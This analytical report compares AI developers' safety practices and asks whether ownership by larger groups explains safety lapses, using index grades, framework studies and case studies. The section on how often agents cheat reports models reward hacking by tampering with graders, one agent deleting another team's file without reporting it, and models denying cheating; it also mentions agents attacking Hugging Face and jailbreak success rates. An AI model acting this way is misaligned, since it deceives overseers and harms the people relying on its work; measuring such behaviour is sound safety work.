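Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its protections had not kept up with the dangers, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the new text as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do.

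One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. OpenAI's framework, for instance, now allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

A serious argument for such conditions is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, the most powerful models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make nobody safer. But this is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The commitments have no exception for a race with competitors.

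Anthropic changed its policy openly when it withdrew its promise to pause, and nobody has shown that it had already reached the point at which the promise would have required a pause. xAI's conduct with Grok Code Fast 1 was worse in this respect, because the company exceeded a limit on dishonesty that was still in force. But outsiders can't put much trust in a promise that a company may withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

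### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices, an index that comes out about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

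Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards, so all nine could have got an A. Each expert graded only the domains in their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

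| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
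| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, which was only a C+. OpenAI's grade is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text, so the numerical scores are safer to rely on.

Google DeepMind is much closer to OpenAI than to Meta or xAI. It received the same C+ as OpenAI and Anthropic for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing before release. The reviewers found its model cards slightly less detailed but put it in the same tier as the other two. This was a fairly good result, given that the company had delayed releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results to the public a year earlier.

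None of the three leading developers had an independent audit of its safety tests. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. This delay matters more now that several developers' agents have caused harm before release.

Reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing Grok's sexual images. For Meta, they cited the New Mexico verdict and the companion chatbots. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, and reviewers pointed to lawsuits over self-harm and deaths. The lawsuits cited for Google DeepMind concerned Character.ai, a chatbot company.

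Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, in December 2025, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Between the two editions, Meta had published a fuller framework and its first preparedness report. Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, so ownership does not explain its rise.

### Do the scores differ by ownership?

Take first the five American companies at the centre of the debate. The integrated developers are Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their average score is

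(2.01 + 1.32 + 0.65) / 3 = 1.33

The average for Anthropic and OpenAI is

(2.66 + 2.28) / 2 = 2.47

The gap is 1.14 points, more than a full letter grade, and both independent developers score above all three integrated ones. With so few companies, this could easily be a coincidence. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so a label unrelated to safety would produce this split one time in ten.

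The index covers four more companies. Alibaba Cloud is part of a large Chinese online retail and computing group, so it counts as an integrated developer and lowers the integrated average to 1.21. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek mainly make their own models, so they count as independent and lower the independent average from 2.47 to 1.32. The gap between the two averages is then 0.11, about a third of the step between a C and a C+.

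DeepSeek is difficult to classify. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, which paid for its early work. A hedge fund doesn't sell cloud computing or run a social network, so it has little for DeepSeek's models to support, which is a reason to call DeepSeek independent. But DeepSeek also had funding from a richer sister business, which is part of what people mean by an integrated developer. Moving it to the other group gives averages of 1.06 and 1.54 and more than quadruples the gap between them.

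| Companies compared | Integrated average | Independent average |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| All nine, DeepSeek as independent | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| All nine, DeepSeek as integrated | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Without xAI, DeepSeek as independent | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| Without Anthropic, DeepSeek as independent | 1.21 | 0.99 |

The integrated developers have the higher average score if either xAI or Anthropic is left out. They also have the higher median, 1.10 compared with 0.88 for the independent developers, when DeepSeek is counted as independent. The result is too fragile to support a general rule about ownership, because removing one company can reverse it.

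Three of the four added companies are Chinese, and the institute warns that Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, including drafts, while American ones publish voluntary promises. Mistral objects, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the method penalises developers whose models anyone can download, because those developers' customers add their own safety controls. Restricting the comparison to American companies avoids most of these problems but leaves only five scores.

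### Bias and gaps in the index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios noted that several of the institute's reviewers share those concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute's views probably lower every company's grades, particularly for existential safety, where none got more than a D+. It is less clear that those views would favour independent developers over integrated ones, since Mistral, which is independent and dismisses such risks, came last.

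xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began. This probably hurt it twice, because taking part is itself an indicator, and because reviewers had less information about its internal practices. They could still see the xAI policies and model cards on which much of the criticism rests. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer either, so missing answers lowered scores in both groups.

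The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it leaves out OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Meta's similar accident. It also leaves out xAI's revised framework of 30 June and Google's long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

Using the index to show that corporate structure affects safety is also partly circular, because one of its four governance indicators concerns a company's legal structure. Reviewers could give credit for arrangements that protect safety from the pressure to make a profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business. The evidence sheet for Google DeepMind and Meta records only that they are for-profit companies.

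When the domain grades are converted back into numbers, a gap of about 1.2 points separates OpenAI and Anthropic from the other three American companies. Without the whole governance domain, the gap is 1.1. By this rough estimate, circularity accounts for little of the difference, and the small number of companies is a much bigger weakness.

### Two studies of companies' promises

Other researchers have compared more companies on narrower questions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

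In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined conduct as well as written policy. They split the 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what 16 signatories, not including xAI, had published by the end of 2024.

| Company | Type of developer | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
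|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Independent | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | Integrated | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | Integrated | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | Integrated | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | Integrated | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | Integrated | 16% | Not covered |
| Nvidia | Integrated | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | Independent | 11% | Not covered |
| Cohere | Independent | 8% | 43% |

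OpenAI and Anthropic lead in both studies, but Cohere, also an independent developer, scores well below Google and Meta. The four independent developers' frameworks average 21.5%. The other eight, including those of the Emirati group G42 and the South Korean internet company Naver, average 17.9%. G42's framework came third with 24%, but Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write it.

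In the White House scores, the big groups Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta average 71%, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI, which mainly made their own models, average 56%. Adding Nvidia and Apple to the first group lowers its average to 58%, because Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence, scored 13%. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. Experience with the most capable models may matter more than being part of a big group, though larger companies also have more staff to write and publish documents.

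Both studies have limitations that affect the cases here. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their promises, regardless of whether they kept them, and cited the missing Grok 4 model card as an example of a broken promise. They also noted that xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's hacking results exceeded, and that the final version omitted them. Their 34% score for Anthropic applies to its May 2025 policy, before the company weakened its promise to pause.

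Wang and colleagues counted an indicator as met if a company had published evidence of a constructive step, even if its other actions conflicted with that step. Meta met the indicator for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child safety organisations. The researchers could not have considered Meta's confidential chatbot rulebook, which Reuters revealed eight months after they stopped collecting evidence.

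The scores also depended on judgement. The two researchers who independently scored the White House commitments agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or about 76%, before the team settled the rest. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but AI Lab Watch, which looked beyond written frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google's relied more on discretionary wording. Meta's higher score in the SaferAI study may therefore reflect stronger written commitments rather than stronger safety practices.

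### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how the models themselves behave. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that marks the work. Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

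| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

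Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. But Google's best and worst models differ by almost 55 percentage points, far more than Gemini 4 Neon differs from the leaders. Both are Google's, so something else must explain the difference, such as the models' size, training or age. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 also cheated more often than Neon. It is unconfirmed whether Gray Swan tested a Meta model for cheating.

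With only 25 scenarios, small differences may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Neon's result. Chance is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the leaders and the high rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The ranking differs on other tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden by an attacker. A single attempt to get past the chemical weapons safeguards worked 5.7% of the time against Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

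Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. His role at OpenAI is a good reason to want another organisation to repeat a test that OpenAI's models won, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the test difficult to repeat exactly.

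In July 2026, UK AISI reported on five leading models that it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI used different tasks from Gray Swan's and tested mostly older models, so both sets of results can be right. A model that rarely cheats on office work may still cheat when its task is to break into a computer.

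## Do ties to a parent company explain the lapses?

A useful way to test whether ownership causes safety lapses is to work out how a parent or sister company could have caused each one, then look for signs that it did. Average scores can't show whether ownership is the cause, because the companies differ in many other ways.

The tie between Grok and X mattered most, because it meant the chatbot's faults led to public abuse of real people. Meta's social networks may also have influenced its chatbot rules. In the other three cases, an independent company would probably have done much the same.

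### How ownership could cause lapses

A parent company may choose release dates to suit its own products. If so, we would expect models to come out before their safety documents are ready, and the laboratory's staff to be asking for more time.

The clearest evidence of product managers in charge comes from Meta, where the unit that built Llama 4 answered to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. He lost control of it after the botched release, according to people quoted in Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). In May 2025 Cox had split the company's AI group into smaller teams. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Meta hoped this would speed up product development, and that it had reorganised the teams in 2023 for a similar reason. The reorganisations show that Meta was in a hurry, but not that Cox or anyone outside the AI group chose to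 advertise the wrong score. Nobody has published evidence that managers of Google's search or cloud business set the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ownership could also leave a laboratory with nobody able to refuse a launch, so that executives elsewhere in the parent company could overrule safety staff who object. The internal Meta messages from 2024 partly fit this explanation, since safety staff pushed for parental controls and lost. But by the employees' account, Zuckerberg and the AI group's own leaders overruled them. Devin Kim makes a similar allegation about xAI, mainly blaming a cofounder of the laboratory.

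A sister platform can give a model posts to learn from and a huge audience on the first day. If these ties explain the lapses, the worst harm should come from the version connected to the platform. This happened in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler on X while the private version reportedly behaved normally. The sexual images support this explanation less well, because Grok's separate app and website could produce them too.

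Finally, a group that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on its services. This should lead to loose limits on features that hold people's attention, such as companions and shareable pictures. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* that advertising still mattered to Meta's investors during its push into AI. The reports that Zuckerberg found cautious chatbots boring fit this explanation well. It doesn't explain the late model cards, because withholding a model card or a report on biological weapons does nothing to keep users online.

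### How a parent could make a laboratory safer

A rich parent can pay for safety work, which can be expensive, and absorb the cost of a delay. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that uses about 20% of its computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expected the monitoring to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build the most advanced models.

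Meta's advertising income lets the company easily withstand a delayed model release. Meta had planned to release a model code-named Avocado in March 2026 but fell behind schedule, according to a New York Times report cited in MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. The delay may have had nothing to do with safety.

Money from a parent company makes caution easier, but independent developers sometimes accept such costs too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

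Large corporate groups also have compliance departments. Under its current framework, Meta requires a risk review before every launch, and a separate internal team checks the product staff's work. But reviewers can accept the wrong standard, as Meta's lawyers, policy staff and engineers did when they approved rules that let chatbots flirt with children.

A parent with other businesses has more to lose from a scandal. Google sells advertising and cloud services to companies that might not want to be associated with a dangerous chatbot. xAI's group had less to protect in 2025 and was short of money, and xAI had the worst record of the three. This fits the idea that a rich and established parent encourages caution, but it is only one comparison. Google also published the Gemini 2.5 Pro results late, despite having a reputation to protect.

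### Who can stop a release?

The companies' own documents give some idea of who has this power, but they describe formal authority, which may differ from what happens in a launch meeting.

| Developer | Who approves a release | Other checks | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The laboratory's Launch Review forum | Separate reviews of products that use the model | Who sits on the forum, and whether it can defy senior executives |
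| Meta | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | A company-wide launch review and board oversight | Whether reviewers can block a launch the chief AI officer wants |
| xAI | Nobody named | Unnamed "risk owners" | Who makes the decision |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can delay a launch | Whether either has used this power |
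| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions | The board and an outside trust receive test summaries | Whether the officer is independent of the managers making the decisions |

Google DeepMind appears to have more control over its releases than one would expect if ties to its parent company explained the lapses. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the forum that approves model releases belongs to the laboratory, and Google reviews finished products separately. A council that includes members of Alphabet's board discusses the long-term risks of AI, but it only makes recommendations.

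Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reveals much less. A model that reaches one of the framework's danger levels needs approval from "the appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, calls the new governance section "thin". The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of Google's executives.

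In its 2026 framework, Google now says it will assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before the model's first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a small number of trusted testers. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to all free users would hardly have qualified for that exception. However, the rule does not require Google to publish the assessment.

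At Meta, the director of alignment and risk can demand more tests or protections, but reports to the chief AI officer, who also leads the people building the models. If employees report that the company has broken its framework, their reports eventually reach both of them. In an earlier version of the framework, Meta promised to involve "senior decision-makers" without saying who they were, so the current text at least makes someone responsible.

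In its June 2026 framework, xAI makes safety evaluations a condition of public release but does not say who judges the results. It says it "may" shut down a system that creates an unjustifiable risk. It spots incidents partly by monitoring comments on X, so the sister platform also gives it a source of warnings. In July 2025, users' complaints had been on X for hours when xAI switched Grok off.

OpenAI's arrangements show that a company's independence doesn't give its safety staff a veto. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without consulting the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the new version changes these arrangements.

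OpenAI's strongest formal check is its board. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that the board's safety committee had gained authority to delay a launch until the company dealt with safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the full board can reverse management's decisions.

Anthropic names a particular official as its executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for having one, while the median score was zero. They could not tell whether the officer makes decisions about risk or checks decisions made by others. An officer who does both has less reason to find fault with those decisions.

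The same researchers scored how well each company's framework provided for oversight and accountability.

| Integrated developers | Score | Independent developers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 38% | Anthropic | 49% |
| Microsoft | 25% | OpenAI | 35% |
| Nvidia | 23% | Magic | 10% |
| Amazon | 21% | Cohere | 7% |
| Naver | 18% | | |
| xAI | 16% | | |
| Meta | 15% | | |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | | |

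Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored lower on their 2025 frameworks than Anthropic and OpenAI, as we would expect if ownership explained the lapses. But they also scored lower than Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, which have large businesses of their own to protect, and higher than the independent developers Magic and Cohere. Developers integrated with a larger business averaged 21%, and independent developers averaged 25%. Since those frameworks were scored, Google has published a section on governance and Meta has named the officials who approve releases.

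### Independent developers depend on others too

OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous amounts of computing power and money, and they get much of both from large technology companies. Anthropic, for example, relies on the parent companies of two direct competitors. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, is a shareholder, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, supplies computing power.

A minority shareholder usually can't choose a launch date or overrule a safety team. But a company that has to raise money soon has a reason to hurry, because new products help it persuade investors. A laboratory inside Google or Meta doesn't have to sell shares to pay for its next model.

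A company can face a conflict between safety and money even without a parent company. OpenAI's non-profit foundation is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its investors, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Those nine have to protect the mission while the business tries to increase its value. The overlap doesn't prove that they favour investors, and one of the other two directors is Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

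### Competition between developers

Many critics think the main cause is a race that affects every developer. Axios reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all supported the idea of slowing down or pausing, but only if other leading developers do so too.

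*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a simple economic model to explain why teams racing to build AI may skimp on safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses an amount of safety work, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

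Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore overtake if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

So the leader can't raise its safety level above Δ/e without losing the race, where Δ is its lead and e is how much the second team minds losing. If the lead is 0.3 and the second team sees no value in losing (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team minds losing half as much (e = 0.5), the leader can double its safety level to 0.6. A larger lead also makes the race safer.

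The model does not include parent companies, but having one could make a team mind losing either more or less. Google would still have other businesses if a rival built the best AI system, so it should worry less about losing than a start-up with only one product. But a rival's chatbot could take users away from Google's search engine, which earns most of the company's money.

Companies' safety frameworks also show signs of competition. OpenAI may relax its protections if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its protections must also remain stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind can consider whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic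 likewise said in its 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards in such a case.

Under such clauses, each careless release can give the next company a reason to lower its standards. Both integrated and independent developers have adopted these clauses, which is evidence that both face the same pressure.

Competition explains skipped tests better than unpublished results, because publishing finished results takes little time. It also doesn't explain why competing companies behave differently. Anthropic faced the same competition as Google but published its system card for Claude Opus 4 on time.

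### Control by one founder

Musk and Zuckerberg each have enough votes to overrule other shareholders. If this control is the main cause of the lapses, we would expect a company's safety limits to follow its founder's wishes, and staff to have little success in resisting those wishes.

There is evidence that Zuckerberg and Musk influenced how their companies' chatbots behaved. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted less restrictive chatbots and rejected parental controls. Musk complained that Grok repeated the media's views, and xAI then told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. New Mexico's attorney general has alleged in lawsuits that both men are personally responsible, but he has not proved that either ordered the specific failures.

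Founder control is hard to separate from ownership, because Musk controlled both xAI and X. But X users were already asking Grok questions in February 2025, a month before xAI bought X, which suggests that Musk's control of both companies mattered more than their legal relationship.

Founder control explains Google's lapses less well. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, but neither is its chief executive. Founder control also can't explain why Meta's safety reports improved while Zuckerberg remained in charge, unless he changed his mind about their value.

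### Too few safety staff

xAI is the strongest example of weak staffing. An employee wrote about two weeks after the release of Grok 4 that the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team, as The Verge reported. The Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in 2026. A team as small as the one the Washington Post described could hardly have tested every update to a chatbot on a large social network.

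A shortage of experienced child safety staff does not explain Meta's chatbot rules. The company had such staff, and they gave clear warnings. Hiring more would have made little difference if leadership kept rejecting their advice.

Independent developers have faced similar doubts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In any case, a company's leaders decide how many safety staff to employ, so a small team often reflects their priorities rather than being a separate cause of lapses.

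### Promises without penalties

Under the Seoul commitments, a company could publish a model card late or not at all in 2025 without paying a fine. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording also made it hard to tell when companies had broken a promise. If weak enforcement caused the lapses, companies of both types should have missed deadlines, and their reporting should have improved as laws came into force.

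OpenAI published several system cards late. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but it still thought these frameworks had "weak teeth".

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is a small sum for such companies; SpaceX, for example, earns that much in about 35 minutes from its computing contract with Anthropic.

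The law may also encourage vaguer promises, because a company can't easily violate a limit it hasn't written down. xAI removed its two numerical limits from the framework about six months after the law took effect. Its reasons are unknown, and it was adapting the document to the EU code of practice at the time.

### Would separate companies have acted differently?

Whether ties to a parent company explain a lapse depends on what would have happened without them. For each case, the table gives the most likely result if the laboratory had kept the same leaders and staff but had raised its money from outside investors and had not belonged to a group with other large businesses. These judgments are based on the evidence above and on what independent developers have done.

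| Case | Causes with the best support | Would the outcome probably have differed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card | Competition and promises without deadlines | No |
| Llama 4's ranking score | Competition and loose rules at LMArena | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Poor testing and the connection to X | Yes in scale, but the fault would probably have remained |
| Grok 4's late model card | Leadership priorities, few safety staff and no penalty | No |
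| Meta's chatbot rules | Zuckerberg's reported wishes and the pursuit of engagement | Uncertain |
| Grok's sexual images | The connection to X, permissive rules and few safety staff | Yes for the public images, less so for the private ones |

OpenAI's record is the best evidence on whether DeepMind's ties to Google explain the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has no parent company, yet it took longer than Google did to publish its cards for deep research and GPT-4o. Without Google's users, a separate DeepMind might have reached fewer people in the model's first three weeks, but even this is doubtful, because OpenAI built a huge audience on its own.

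An independent company developing Llama 4 would have had at least as much reason to promote a high score. Without Meta's advertising income to fall back on, it might have needed the publicity to attract investors. Meta's resources may have helped it test more versions than its competitors, but promoting one version and releasing another requires almost no resources.

Ownership also does not easily explain the missing Grok 4 card. Neither X nor its advertisers gained anything obvious from the omission. xAI already belonged to SpaceX when it published the later Grok 4.6 card on the day of release, so being part of a larger group did not prevent prompt publication.

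The posts praising Hitler would probably have been a much smaller scandal without X. An ordinary chatbot given the same instructions might still have written something hateful, but mostly to one user at a time. If xAI had been a separate company, it could still have paid X for permission to run a public account. But X could have disconnected the account once the posts became embarrassing, and its managers might have done so sooner without a corporate tie to xAI.

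This argument is stronger for the sexual images. If X had not built Grok into its replies, people would have had to make the images in Grok's app and post them themselves. X's record engagement gave it a reason to tolerate the feature, so a separate X might not have acted quickly either. There would probably still have been far fewer public images, because fewer people would have seen others making them and copied the idea.

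Meta's chatbot rules are the hardest case to judge. The company could offer companions to teenagers who already used Instagram, and Zuckerberg reportedly compared the opportunity with Snapchat and TikTok, rivals of his social networks. That suggests Meta's main business influenced the decision. But any company that sells companion chatbots wants people to keep talking to them. Character.ai, which began as a separate start-up, has faced lawsuits over harm to young users, and so has OpenAI. A separate company under Zuckerberg might have written similar rules, though it would have reached fewer children.

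### Changes in ownership and changes in safety

Ties to a parent company can't explain all six cases, because three of them began at xAI before it had a parent. However, xAI's sister company X contributed to the harm in two of those three.

Companies with similar ownership also score very differently. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Google DeepMind and xAI are 1.36 points apart, a larger gap than the one between the integrated and independent averages among the five American companies. Something other than ownership can therefore affect the scores at least as much.

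Safety practices have also improved while ownership stayed the same. Meta rose in the index, and Google published its Gemini 3 Pro model card on time. Unchanged ownership cannot explain these improvements, though it could still have made both companies start from a lower level. Public criticism, upcoming laws and new managers are more plausible explanations.

xAI offers the only before-and-after comparison, since it gained a parent in February 2026. Its results since then are mixed: it published the Grok 4.6 card promptly, but its framework has become harder to check. Its fall in the index does not settle the matter, because reviewers cited the sexual images, which came before the purchase. SpaceX also prepared for and completed its share sale during these months, and new laws came into force in California. With so many changes at once, nobody can say which of them SpaceX's ownership caused.
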